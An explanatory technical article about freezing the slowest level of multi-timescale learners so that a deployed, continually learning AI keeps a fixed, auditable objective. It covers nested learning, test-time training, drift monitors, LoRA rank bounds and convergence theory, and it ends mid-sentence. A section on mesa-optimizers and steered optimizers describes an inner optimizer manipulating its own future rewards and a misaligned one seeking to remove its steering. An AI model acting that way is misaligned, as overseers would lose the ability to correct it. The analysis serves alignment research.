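# Freezing the slowest level of a multi-timescale learner to keep its objective fixed

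## What a multi-timescale learner is and what the proposal would freeze

A multi-timescale learner is a machine-learning system whose parameters change at different speeds while it runs. Some change with every word the system reads, others once in many thousands of words, and some almost never. Interest in such systems comes from research on continual learning, the attempt to build models that keep learning after release. Most large language models cannot do this. Their developers train them on a large body of text, shape their behaviour with further training, and then release them with fixed parameters. What a user teaches the model in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless outside software saves it and gives it back to the model later.

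When a model's parameters are fixed, the model people use is the same one that people tested. This is no longer true if the model keeps learning. One proposal would restore part of this benefit by freezing the slowest-changing parameters at release, keeping the loss used to train them (the numerical measure of error that training reduces) fixed, and letting only the faster parts continue to learn. The hope is that whatever the system aims at is in the slow part and stays there, where auditors can inspect it.

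### Two learning processes in one network

Linear attention, a cheap relative of the attention mechanism in today's language models, is about the smallest component that contains two learning processes. It reads a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a vector $x_t$ for each token. Three trained matrices, the projections, turn that vector into a key, a value and a query:

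$$k_t = W_k x_t, \quad v_t = W_v x_t, \quad q_t = W_q x_t$$

The key is a label for filing something, the value is the thing to file, and the query is a label for looking something up. The component then writes to a memory matrix $M$ and reads from it:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \quad y_t = M_t q_t$$

If $M$ starts at zero, the output $y_t$ is the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. With perpendicular keys of length one, a query equal to the third key returns exactly the third value. Real keys overlap, so a query returns a mixture of stored values. This mixing results from compressing a text of any length into a matrix of fixed size.

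*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google and Columbia, argues that this is a form of learning. Take $-\langle M k_t, v_t \rangle$ as the memory's error on one pair, which falls as the memory's answer to $k_t$ lines up with $v_t$. Its gradient with respect to $M$ is $-v_t k_t^{\top}$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, and with a step size of one that gives exactly the write rule above. So the memory has its own loss to reduce while the system runs, called its inner objective. Developers set the projections before deployment by training the whole network on a separate outer loss, normally the error in predicting the next token, and no gradient from the inner process reaches the projections.

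The projections are therefore slow weights, and $M$ is fast state. Substituting the projections into the write rule makes each write $W_v x_t x_t^{\top} W_k^{\top}$. Everything that enters the memory passes through slow weights, which is the basic intuition behind freezing them. However, $x_t$ depends on the incoming text.

Researchers now use the terms "slow weights" and "fast weights" for more than matrices. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), the slow weights are all the parameters of a language model, and the "fast weights" are the text of its prompts. A search procedure rewrites the prompts and keeps a varied handful of those that score well. The slow weights also keep training, so this system is not an example of a freeze. Fast state is best understood just as broadly, as everything that changes after deployment, including a memory matrix, small adapter weights trained on top of a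 fixed model, the text in the context window, and notes that an agent saves to disk.

### Counting updates

Behrouz and colleagues order the parts of a system by how often they update. Their unit of time is one update step over one data point, and a component's update frequency is its number of updates per unit of time. Components with the same frequency form a level. If two components update equally often but one needs the other's current state to compute its own, the one that must be computed first counts as faster. The definition gives higher numbers to slower levels, but a figure in the same paper puts the slower blocks in the first level and the faster ones in the second, so the names "slowest level" and "faster levels" are clearer than numbers.

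The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, has parts at opposite extremes of this measure. It alternates attention with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold much of what the model learned in training. Behrouz and colleagues give attention an update frequency of infinity and the feed-forward blocks a frequency of zero. Attention gets infinity because the standard kind keeps every earlier token in the context and computes its answer afresh from all of them for each new token, so there are no intermediate steps to count. The feed-forward blocks get zero because they never change after training. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) likewise describes attention as short-term memory for the immediate context and the feed-forward networks as long-term memory for knowledge from pre-training.

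The frequency of zero describes a deployed model, since the feed-forward blocks change with every batch of data during training. The infinite frequency applies only to the attention computation, because attention's projection matrices are fixed after release like the rest of the model's weights. An ordinary chatbot therefore already has a frozen slowest level with one extremely fast level on top, so evidence about how much a prompt can change its behavior bears on the proposal, if only on its simplest case.

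The continuum memory system of Behrouz and colleagues is an attempt to fill the range of update frequencies between zero and infinity. It replaces the single feed-forward block with a chain of blocks, each feeding the next and each with its own update period. A block's weights stay fixed during its period while error signals accumulate, and at the end the block makes one update from their sum. In a language model, these error signals come from the next-token prediction loss. The ordinary Transformer is the special case with one block and an update frequency of zero.

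Sensorimotor AI's *Nested Learning* (2026), a summary of a talk by Ali Behrouz, describes blocks that update as often as every token or as rarely as every 100,000 tokens. Over a text of one million tokens, a block that updates at every token changes 1,000,000 times, one with a period of 1,000 tokens changes 1,000 times, one with a period of 100,000 tokens changes 10 times, and a frozen block never changes. In a podcast interview published in June 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning*, Behrouz recalled that the experiments used a narrower range, with periods of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. Those periods give about 7,800, 1,950 and 490 updates over the same million tokens, so even the slowest of the three blocks would be far from frozen.

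Each of the ten updates applies the summed error from 100,000 tokens, so a block that changes seldom may still change a lot. How far it moves depends on its learning rate, the factor that scales every step. Behrouz and colleagues point out that as this factor goes to zero, the blocks stay close to their initial values. Frequency and learning rate are set separately, and setting either to zero freezes the block. An "almost frozen" level, with a low frequency and an ordinary learning rate, is not guaranteed to stay close to its initial values.

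The effect of freezing also depends on how the faster blocks get their starting values. In one version of the continuum memory system, the slowest level learns the starting values of every block in the chain. Freezing that level therefore fixes the values each block returns to when the system resets and discards its fast state. In the fully nested version, each level learns the starting values only for the next faster level. If the slowest level of a three-level system of this kind is frozen, the fastest level still resets to values that the middle level continues to revise.

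Knowledge can also move from faster levels into slower ones, which is called consolidation. In the interview, Behrouz described one way to do this: copy the model, let the copy's fast block update and so lose its old contents, then train the copy's slow block until the copy's outputs match the original's. The slow block then holds the knowledge that the fast block lost. Freezing the slowest level would prevent the last step of consolidation, in which knowledge moves into that level.

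### What exactly would stay fixed

With these terms the proposal fits in a few lines. Write $\theta$ for the slow weights and $\varphi_t$ for the fast state at time $t$. The output depends on both, and so does the next fast state:

$$y_t = F_\theta(x_t, \varphi_t), \quad \varphi_{t+1} = U_\theta(\varphi_t, x_t)$$

$U$ is the update rule. Before deployment, developers choose $\theta$ to make the outer loss small, averaged over many texts, while the fast state learns. At deployment they set the update frequency of $\theta$ to zero, which freezes the token embeddings, the attention projections and the feed-forward blocks of the slowest level. The freeze should also cover easily overlooked items such as the learned starting values of the faster levels and any learned step sizes or gates that control how strongly those levels write. If part of the update rule sits in the fast state, as in designs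 whose memory modifies itself, that part can still change after the freeze.

Holding the outer loss fixed is a different kind of commitment, because the system need not compute that loss once training has ended. The developers commit to not training $\theta$ further, on that loss or a new one. Everything in $\varphi$ may still change. Faster levels may consolidate into one another, the context may grow, and the system may save notes, as long as none of this writes to $\theta$.

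The design is meant to provide stability and auditability. Stability means that the objective training put into the slow weights will not drift as the system learns. Auditability means that an inspection of the slow weights before release stays valid afterwards, because those weights remain bit-for-bit identical. Both assume that the objective is a property of $\theta$ alone. The equations don't support this assumption, because freezing $\theta$ fixes the function $F$, but one of its inputs, $\varphi_t$, keeps changing.

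### Who has proposed it

The closest thing to an explicit statement of the proposal is a question on a slide in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan's 2025 keynote at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAS). Chan begins with the problems continual learning creates for current safety practices. Developers publish model cards, which report a model's test results at release, but those results may not hold once the model has changed. They also train behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is massive and expensive and, in Chan's view, impossible to repeat over and over. She then turns to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web. Experience touches the outer edge, while the inner beliefs, such as the rules of logic and fundamental values, have strong support and people hold on to them more tightly. Chan asks whether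 existing algorithms could give neural networks something similar by "having core beliefs modules that are unchanged".

In the February 2026 version of the slides, the phrase has become "unchanging core beliefs modules", and it is still posed as a question. Chan names two families of algorithm that might work. Prioritized replay retrains a model on selected old data, and elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Both discourage change without ruling it out, so neither is a freeze. She also asks the harder question of whether anyone can ensure that the inner beliefs are the "right" ones. Citing 2025 work by Michaud and others, Chan notes that skills in neural networks are hierarchical and "non-local", so one cannot easily isolate a skill from the broad foundation under it. If values are like skills in this respect, there may be no compact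 module to freeze, and the developer would have to freeze nearly everything.

Nested Learning supplies the vocabulary for the proposal but does not make it. Behrouz and colleagues remark that a designer might want to stop the data processing in one level, with the end of pre-training as their example. But in a system that learns continually, they expect the store of pre-training knowledge to keep updating, though rarely. When the interview host asked Behrouz about value drift, he said that he had no very concrete idea of how to solve it. He did suggest a direction, opposite to a freeze, in which the model learns from human feedback and then transfers what it has learned into its more persistent components, so that it does not wander from those values later. He said the transfer step should also keep out bad lessons. A pupil whose only painting teacher is a poor one will learn to paint badly,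 he said, but can practise, ask others and compare before the lesson settles into long-term knowledge. On that view the safeguard is a filter between levels, and a freeze is the strictest possible filter because it blocks good lessons along with bad ones.

Other work assumes that the target should change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, treats desirable behaviour as dynamic and sometimes contested. It presents "continual alignment" as a sum of terms, including one that rewards satisfying current preferences and another, with an adjustable coefficient, that penalises departure from earlier aligned versions of the model. The penalty is a soft anchor, since all the model's weights can still change and a strong enough pull from current preferences will outweigh it.

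No published paper appears to develop the whole proposal, which would mean naming the parameters to freeze, fixing the outer loss and testing whether the faster levels still change the objective. Terminology varies, so one may exist under another name. For now, most of the evidence has to come from similar designs built for other purposes.

### A design that already freezes most of the network

Test-time training means updating some of a model's weights on the text it is reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to handle long documents. The model is a Transformer whose attention reaches back only 8K tokens. To retain anything older, it predicts each next token, measures the error, and takes one gradient step after every 1K tokens.

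Those steps update only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. In the 760-million-parameter version, they update 6 of the 24 layers, with 88 million parameters, or roughly 12 per cent of the total. The embeddings, normalization layers and attention layers stay fixed because updating them at test time made the outer training process unstable. Each block that does update also contains a second feed-forward layer that stays static, which is the part that most resembles a protected core. Tandon and colleagues describe this layer as "safe" storage for pre-trained knowledge that the model might otherwise forget during test-time training. They do not present it as a safeguard for goals or values.

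Tandon and colleagues chose how much to freeze based on performance. With only one or three layers updating, the model did not use longer contexts the way a Transformer with full attention does. With six it did, and twelve gave about the same result. They warn that other set-ups, especially those with even longer contexts, might need a different choice. That is a small sign of pressure to freeze less of the model, since a system with more to remember may need more layers that can update.

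The design also shows how much slow weights can have to do with learning. Let $W_0$ be the starting value of the updating layers and $W_{t-1}$ their value just before the model predicts token $t$ (taking one step per token, for simplicity). An ordinary training procedure would choose $W_0$ to minimise the average error of the model as it stands:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t(W_0)$$

Tandon and colleagues minimise the error that the model makes while it is learning:

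$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The second procedure requires differentiating through the gradient steps. In a toy version of the model without attention, it came close to full attention, while the ordinary procedure did only slightly better than no test-time training. The outer loss therefore trains the slow weights to make the faster level learn well. The current values of the updating layers are fast state, but $W_0$, their starting point for each new document, is a slow weight fixed before deployment.

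Here the inner objective and the outer loss are the same formula, next-token prediction. This avoids the mismatch between the two losses found in linear attention, which has a separate key-value objective. But sharing a formula doesn't control which text the model learns from. Outside training, the model applies the inner objective to whatever text comes in, including text it generated itself. Once its generated tokens fill a batch of 1K, it takes a gradient step on them too.

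The results only partly support the proposal. They show that a network of up to 3 billion parameters can keep most of its parameters fixed, learn in the rest and still work well as a language model. The experiments measured prediction error, speed and the retrieval of facts from long texts, but nothing about an objective. The longest context was 128K tokens, so the fast state went through about 128 updates before it was reset, whereas the proposal concerns systems that might learn for months. The updating layers are at the output end of the network, in blocks that also contain frozen attention and static layers. This layout matters because the output of the frozen first three quarters has to pass through weights that the incoming text has already altered.

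## What stays constant when the slowest level is frozen

If $s_t$ is the fast state, the two equations from the previous section are $s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t; \theta)$ and $y_t = F(s_t, x_t; \theta)$. Many systems fit this form. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, describe any layer that processes a sequence by its initial state, update rule and output rule. In ordinary self-attention, the state is a list, and the update rule appends each new token's key and value to it. In the test-time training layers they propose, the state is the weights of a small model, and the update rule is a gradient step.

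Suppose the developers freeze both $\theta$ and the starting state $s_0$. Substituting the update rule into itself, step after step, removes the fast state from the equations:

$$y_t = B_\theta(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Freezing the slowest level keeps $B_\theta$, the mapping from the whole history of inputs to the current output, constant. If we count any random numbers used in sampling as inputs, two copies that receive the same inputs in the same order will behave identically, however long they have been running.

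That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a system that keeps training $\theta$ by a fixed recipe is also a fixed function of its history if $\theta$ counts as part of the state. Freezing $\theta$ further ensures that history can affect behaviour only through $s$, so discarding $s$ restores exactly the system that the developers tested.

The response to a given input can still change whenever $s_t$ does. A property that holds for $B_\theta$ after every history will still hold after a year of deployment. If the developers checked a property only at $s_0$ or after short conversations, the freeze does not guarantee that it holds in later states. A frozen system therefore keeps its objective only if the objective is a property of the whole mapping. That objective may still differ from the one training was intended to produce.

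### What it means to keep the outer loss fixed

The proposal also keeps the outer loss fixed, which can mean that the loss is a historical fact, that it serves as a monitor, or that it drives the faster levels.

It is a historical fact in the layers of Sun and colleagues. While the system runs, the memory weights $W$ change so as to reduce

$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2$$

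The memory model $f$ is trained to reconstruct one view of the token from another, and the frozen projections $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ define the two views. Sun and colleagues interpret the outer training as choosing one reconstruction task from a family of them to improve next-token prediction. After deployment, the choice is over and nobody computes a gradient from the outer loss. The developers could delete the code for that loss without changing any output, so saying that the outer loss stays fixed means only that $\theta$ stays fixed. The formula of the inner objective does persist. If the memory processes text on which good reconstruction no longer helps prediction, no signal from the outer loss will correct it.

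Developers can instead keep computing the outer loss as a monitor. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor for classifiers that adapt to unlabelled data after release. The classifier adapts by reducing a substitute for its error, such as the entropy of its predictions, while the monitor tracks the error itself. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment is more than a set tolerance above an upper bound on the original model's error on its original data.

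The method limits the probability of a false alarm but does not guarantee that a failure is caught quickly. Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 50 per cent, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Even without sampling error, the running average needs another 143 steps to pass 15 per cent. The monitor also needs the right answers. When they are missing, Schirmer and colleagues substitute the model's own uncertainty, which works only while uncertainty separates the model's errors from its correct answers well enough. For next-token prediction, the right answer arrives with the next token of the incoming text, but a loss built on human ratings requires people to keep rating. The monitor does not change $U$ or $F$, so nothing improves until people respond to the alarm, for example by taking the model offline and retraining it.

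In the third arrangement, the faster levels learn from the outer loss. In the test-time training model of Tandon and colleagues, for example, the updating layers follow the gradient of the next-token loss on incoming text. One reason to prefer this arrangement is performance. In a test with 760-million-parameter models, a baseline without test-time training had a loss of 2.827, and a version whose layers each learned by key-value reconstruction had 2.819. Replacing the separate reconstruction losses with a single next-token loss at the end of the network lowered the loss to 2.806, which accounts for more than half of the total gain over the baseline.

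Here the formula is fixed, but its minimum is not, because the same formula applied to new text has a new minimum.

### Mesa-optimizers and steered optimizers

The difference between a historical loss and a driving loss matters most if the inner system has goals. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) compares two ways of building such a system. Byrnes uses "optimizer" to mean an algorithm that, at least sometimes, plans ahead and searches over possible actions to achieve a goal.

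In one scenario, a training process searches over many algorithms by running, scoring and adjusting a candidate, perhaps over millions of episodes. If the resulting algorithm is itself an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the score used to select it. In the other scenario, programmers write the inner learning algorithm and let it run, possibly only once, without ever resetting it. A base layer monitors it in real time and sends rewards or other signals, from which the inner layer forms its goals. Byrnes calls this a steered optimizer. He thinks the human brain works roughly this way, with the neocortex learning and planning while the subcortex sends the rewards.

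A frozen system with a historical loss is like a mesa-optimizer after the search has ended. Any goals it has came from training, and the loss will no longer add to them or correct them. A driving loss keeps steering the system after deployment, so it can still correct goals, but new goals can also form even though the formula stays the same. Byrnes gives the example of trying a new food that tastes wonderful. The subcortex sends a reward, and the person now wants to eat that food again and may make elaborate plans to get it, although the reward system itself has not changed.

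An optimizer can also learn to anticipate its own steering. Someone who avoids a drug for fear of addiction is preventing the reward system from installing a goal. Byrnes describes nearly every "productivity hack" as a scheme to manipulate one's own future rewards. Freezing the reward formula would not prevent this, because the optimizer changes the situations to which the formula is applied. A reader argued in the comments that a misaligned steered optimizer has an incentive to remove the steering as fast as possible. Byrnes thought a system might be steered into accepting further steering, but he did not want to rely on guesses about which abilities it would develop first.

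The comparison only partly fits current multi-timescale learners. Their update rule comes from a training search rather than hand-coding, so a driving loss would put them in both of Byrnes's categories, where he also places the brain. A gradient step on a prediction error is also much simpler than a reward for an action, and nothing Tandon and colleagues measured suggests that their updating layers plan anything.

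### When a fast memory outweighs the frozen part

A system does not need goals for its fast state to override its slow weights. Take a system whose output is one number, where a positive number is the intended answer. The frozen part always contributes $+1$. A fast memory $m$ starts at zero, adds its own value to the output, and follows

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.3\,v$$

where $v$ is the incoming value. This is a scalar version of a rule that Behrouz and colleagues give for a family of linear-attention memories, $M_t = \alpha M_{t-1} + \eta v_t k_t^{\top}$, with the key and the query both set to one. The retention factor $\alpha = 0.9$ and the write strength $\eta = 0.3$ belong to the frozen update rule.

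Deployment now supplies $v = -1$ at every step. The table gives the total output alongside the total for the same system with a write strength of 0.05.

| Step | Total with $\eta = 0.3$ | Total with $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.865 |
| 4 | −0.032 | 0.828 |
| 10 | −0.954 | 0.674 |
| Limit | −2 | 0.5 |

With the stronger writes, the memory tends to $-3$, and the total turns negative at the fourth step. With the weaker writes, it tends to $-0.5$, and the total stays positive. The frozen part has the same value in both columns at every step.

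The general condition comes from summing a geometric series. After $n$ steps with a constant input,

$$m_n = \eta v\,(1 + \alpha + \cdots + \alpha^{n-1}) = \eta v\,\frac{1-\alpha^n}{1-\alpha}$$

(A frozen starting value other than zero would add $\alpha^n m_0$, which fades.) The size of the memory therefore never exceeds $\eta|v|/(1-\alpha)$. If the inputs vary, the same bound holds with $|v|$ at its largest value. Call the frozen contribution the margin $c$. No sequence of inputs can flip the sign as long as

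$$c > \frac{\eta\,|v|}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and inputs no larger than one, a margin of 1 is enough for any write strength below 0.1. A system that retains its memory for longer needs a larger frozen margin, or weaker writes, to keep the total from changing sign. If the write strength is 0.05 but $\alpha$ rises to 0.99, the memory tends to $-5$ and the total turns negative at step 23. With $\alpha = 1$, as in the basic linear attention of the previous section, the memory never decays, so no finite margin is enough, and a write strength of 0.05 turns the total negative at step 21.

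Whether weaker writes help depends on the update rule. Another family of memories uses the delta rule, which corrects the difference between what the memory returns and what it should return. In the scalar case the rule is $m \leftarrow (1-\eta)m + \eta v$. Here $1-\alpha$ equals $\eta$, so the write strength cancels and the margin has to exceed $|v|$ itself. With $v = -1.2$, lowering $\eta$ from 0.3 to 0.05 only delays when the total turns negative, from step 6 to step 35.

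The bound has some practical value because, for a simple memory of this kind, developers could calculate both sides of the inequality before release. The frozen projections and normalization layers limit how large $v$ can get. If the gates depend on the input, as in some designs, developers can use the largest $\alpha$ and $\eta$ the gates can produce. For the matrix memory, the right-hand side also includes the maximum lengths of the key and query. But freezing does not ensure that the inequality holds. Training sets $\alpha$ and $\eta$ to predict text well, so developers would have to impose the margin as a separate requirement.

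The example also assumes that the frozen part and the memory are added together. A linear-attention block multiplies them, returning $M_t q_t$, where $M_t$ is the memory and the query $q_t$ is a frozen function of the input. Reversing the sign of the memory therefore reverses the output, however large the query is. In a deep network, later layers mix both kinds of contribution, so no single number defines the margin.

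### Where the fast state settles

Deployment data will rarely consist of the same value over and over. The usual tool for noisy data and parts that learn at different speeds is two-timescale stochastic approximation, a theory widely used in reinforcement learning. It studies a pair of updates:

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + a_n\,[h(s_n, \theta_n) + \text{noise}]$$
$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + b_n\,[g(s_n, \theta_n) + \text{noise}]$$

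The step sizes $b_n$ shrink faster than $a_n$, so the slow variable $\theta$ hardly moves on the timescale of the fast variable $s$. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates his classic 1997 result. If the averaged motion $ds/dt = h(s, \theta)$, with $\theta$ held fixed, has a single stable resting point $\lambda(\theta)$, then $s$ ends up there, and $\theta$ moves as though $s$ had already arrived.

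The theorem's conditions are demanding. The functions $h$, $g$ and $\lambda$ must be Lipschitz, meaning that the change in output is at most a constant multiple of the change in input. The noise must average zero and have limited variance. The step sizes must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and both variables must stay bounded. The theorem also describes only the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) shows that in runs of finite length, the fast variable stays near its resting point with high probability while the slow one is still moving.

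Freezing sets $b_n$ to zero, so the approximation that $\theta$ is constant becomes exact. This leaves the simpler one-timescale problem of whether $s$ reaches $\lambda(\theta)$.

The resting point depends on the data through $h$, although the notation $\lambda(\theta)$ shows only the slow weights. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines $h$ as the average of the raw update over the long-run distribution of the data, which it assumes is unique. A fuller notation would be $\lambda(\theta, P)$, where $P$ is that distribution.

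In the scalar example, the resting point is $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[v]/(1-\alpha)$, or three times the average input. Suppose each input is $-1$ with probability $p$ and $+1$ otherwise. The total then averages $1 + 3(1-2p)$, which is negative when $p$ exceeds two thirds. Two deployments of the same frozen system could therefore settle on opposite signs if users send $-1$ with probability 0.6 in one and 0.7 in the other.

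This memory never fully settles, because its step size is constant. With balanced, independent inputs it averages zero but fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.69, so the total occasionally falls below zero. Shrinking the steps to zero would remove the fluctuation, but the system would eventually stop learning, which would defeat the purpose of leaving the faster levels free.

Boundedness also needs to be proved, though many earlier proofs assumed it. Mahadevan and colleagues derive it for correlated data by showing that the fast variable never exceeds $K(1 + \lVert \theta^{\max} \rVert)$, where $\theta^{\max}$ is the largest slow variable so far. With frozen slow weights, the second factor would be a known constant, but $K$ depends on the particular run of data. So even if the lemma carries over to a full freeze, it would not give developers a bound they could calculate in advance.

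All of this assumes that the data keep the same long-run distribution. If they do not, the resting point itself moves and the fast state trails behind it. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, measures how well a learner can follow. He considers linear updates with a constant step size $\gamma$ that pull towards a moving target, with $\kappa$ for the strength of the pull. The expected squared error, added up over $T$ steps, is at most

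$$\frac{e_1^2}{\gamma\kappa} + \frac{\gamma\,\tau\sigma^2 T}{\kappa(2-\gamma\kappa)} + \frac{W_T}{\gamma^2\kappa^2}$$

The first term comes from the initial error $e_1$. The second comes from noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which the factor $\tau$ inflates when successive errors are correlated. The last is the lag, where $W_T$ is the sum of the target's squared movements. The scalar memory fits this scheme with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$. If its target falls by 0.05 at every step, the memory trails it by 0.5.

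Larger steps reduce the lag but amplify the noise, and the best step size depends on how fast the target moves. If a frozen update rule uses a constant step size, somebody chose it before knowing how fast the deployment data would change. A better update rule would still leave some error. For a scalar model with Gaussian noise, Khodadadian proves that over a wide range of drift rates no estimator, even one that sees future observations, can beat the well-tuned constant step by more than a constant factor. If the drift continues at a steady rate, the total error grows in proportion to time.

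In tracking theory, error is the distance from the target, and here the current data determine the target. A memory with no tracking error would therefore change behaviour with every shift in the average input. Some lag helps keep the objective stable. In the scalar example, three hostile inputs starting from an empty memory are too few to flip the sign.

Khodadadian's targets move on a schedule that the system's outputs do not affect. In deployment, a system's outputs often affect its later inputs, because users respond to them or because the system learns from its own text. Borkar allows for this by letting the data distribution depend on the current state, and he drops the assumption of a single resting point. In the scalar example, if each new input repeats the sign of the last total, as if users echoed the system, then starting from zero the memory climbs to $+3$ and the total to $+4$.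 But if the first four inputs are $-1$ and the echo starts only after them, the total is already slightly negative, and the echo drives the memory to $-3$. It stays there until someone resets it or supplies enough positive inputs.

A system can also have multiple resting points without feedback. Borkar's simplest example is gradient descent on a non-convex loss, which can have several separate minima. The layers of a language model that update by gradient steps at test time generally descend a non-convex loss too. In such cases, his general theorem narrows the fast state's long-run behavior only to a set of possible patterns, which can include cycles. Borkar writes that finding a rule for which pattern the system will follow is still "a challenge".

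## How much a network with frozen weights can still learn: theorems and their limits

A frozen system is a fixed mapping from its history of inputs to its output, but that mapping can itself be a learning algorithm. Theorems about how much a network's behaviour can change while its weights stay constant seem to disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the weights were chosen. Some theorems let the mathematician design the frozen weights to suit the result, while others take the weights that training produced, as a developer who has just frozen a model must do.

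### Learning with constant weights

In 1990 Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell showed that a recurrent network with constant weights can carry out a learning algorithm in its activations, the numbers it passes from one step to the next. An ordinary learner has one equation for its output and another for changing its weights. Both equations are functions, and a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. A larger recurrent network can therefore store the learner's weights in some of its activations and use its own constant weights to compute both equations.

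Take a learner that predicts $y$ as $ux$ and corrects itself by the rule

$$u \leftarrow u + 0.5\,(y - ux)\,x$$

In the larger network, $u$ is an activation. If the network keeps receiving $x = 1$ and $y = 2$ during deployment, $u$ moves from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If the data then switch to $y = -2$, $u$ falls to −0.125 and then to −1.0625, so the prediction changes sign even though no weight has changed.

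The argument requires bounded inputs and activations, enough units, and a run of finite length, because approximation errors can build up. Someone must also find the right weights, and Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell showed in 2001 that ordinary training can do this. They trained a recurrent network by gradient descent on many small tasks, supplying each correct answer one step late, and then froze its weights. The network could still learn new functions of the same family, such as quadratics in two variables, from examples alone. Freezing the slowest level therefore does not stop a learning algorithm that training has already built into it.

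Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine proved a counterpart for faster levels that learn by gradient descent. They studied gradient-based meta-learning, in which outer training chooses starting weights that work well on a new task after one or two gradient steps. Tandon and colleagues choose the starting values of their updating layers in much the same way. Finn and Levine showed that a deep enough network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, can approximate any continuous function of a training example and a new input. It does so by taking one gradient step on the example and then running a normal forward pass on the new input, from starting weights chosen for that function. With several examples, the function must not depend on their order. The gradient of the loss must also preserve the information in the correct answer, as it does for squared error.

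The theorem covers a very wide class of learning algorithms, because a learning algorithm turns examples and a new input into an answer. But it uses different starting weights for each algorithm. Freezing the starting weights fixes one algorithm, and the theorem doesn't show what that algorithm leaves intact.

### The rank an adapter needs

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a trainable matrix $\Delta W$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions in which it can act. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) worked out what rank is enough to turn a frozen network into an arbitrary target network.

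They start with a purely linear network, a product of $L$ frozen matrices of size $D \times D$, and a single target matrix $\overline{W}$. Let $E$ be the target minus the frozen product. If every layer gets an adapter of rank at most $R$, the smallest achievable error is

$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of $E$, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. The adapters together behave like one correction of rank $RL$, and the match is exact once $RL$ reaches the rank of $E$. The proof assumes that the frozen matrices, and certain partly corrected products, are invertible. Zeng and Lee call this mild, since randomly generated matrices satisfy it.

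For fully connected ReLU networks, the sufficient rank is

$$R \ge D \times \frac{\text{depth of target}}{\text{depth of frozen network}}$$

For a Transformer and a target of the same size, adapters on the attention matrices with a rank of half the embedding size are enough to match the target. The proof for ReLU networks groups the frozen layers into blocks, one for each layer of the target, and raises the biases until every unit in all but the last layer of each block is active. Those layers then act linearly, and the adapters correct the product of their matrices. The frozen weight matrices are unchanged, but the network no longer computes what it was trained to compute. The proof requires trainable biases, so it doesn't cover a freeze that includes them.

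These thresholds are large. An adapter of rank $R$ on a $D \times D$ matrix stores $2DR$ numbers, so when its rank is half the embedding size, it stores as many numbers as the matrix it modifies. In the fully connected case, the adapters at the threshold store twice as many numbers as the target's weight matrices. For an embedding size of 4,096, the Transformer threshold is 2,048, whereas practitioners often use ranks like 8 or 16.

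A much smaller adapter may still be enough to change an objective. Suppose the frozen layer is the 2×2 identity matrix and the target reverses the first output while keeping the second. Then

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank one, so a rank-one adapter makes the change exactly. A cap on rank limits how many directions an adapter can alter, without protecting any one of them. How many directions matter to the objective of a language model is an empirical question. Zeng and Lee also prove only that suitable adapters exist, and leave aside whether training would find them or whether the result would generalize.

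### A context as a temporary change of weights

A prompt adds no weights at all, yet its effect on a Transformer block is mathematically the same as a change to a weight matrix, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training*. Their simplest case is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. For a query token $x$, let $A$ be the attention output without the context and $A + \delta A$ the output with it. A changed matrix $W + \Delta W$ reproduces the effect of the context if

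$$(W + \Delta W)A = W(A + \delta A), \quad \text{that is,} \quad \Delta W\, A = W\,\delta A$$

Provided $A$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A^{\top}}{\lVert A \rVert^2}$$

because multiplying by $A$ gives $A^{\top}A = \lVert A \rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator. The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one (or zero, if the context has no effect). It is also the smallest solution. Any other solution adds a matrix $N$ with $NA = 0$, and $N$ is perpendicular to $\Delta W$ when one treats matrices as long vectors, so adding it can only increase the total size.

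Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity, with $A = (1, 0)$ without the context and $(1, 2)$ with it. Then $\delta A = (0, 2)$ and

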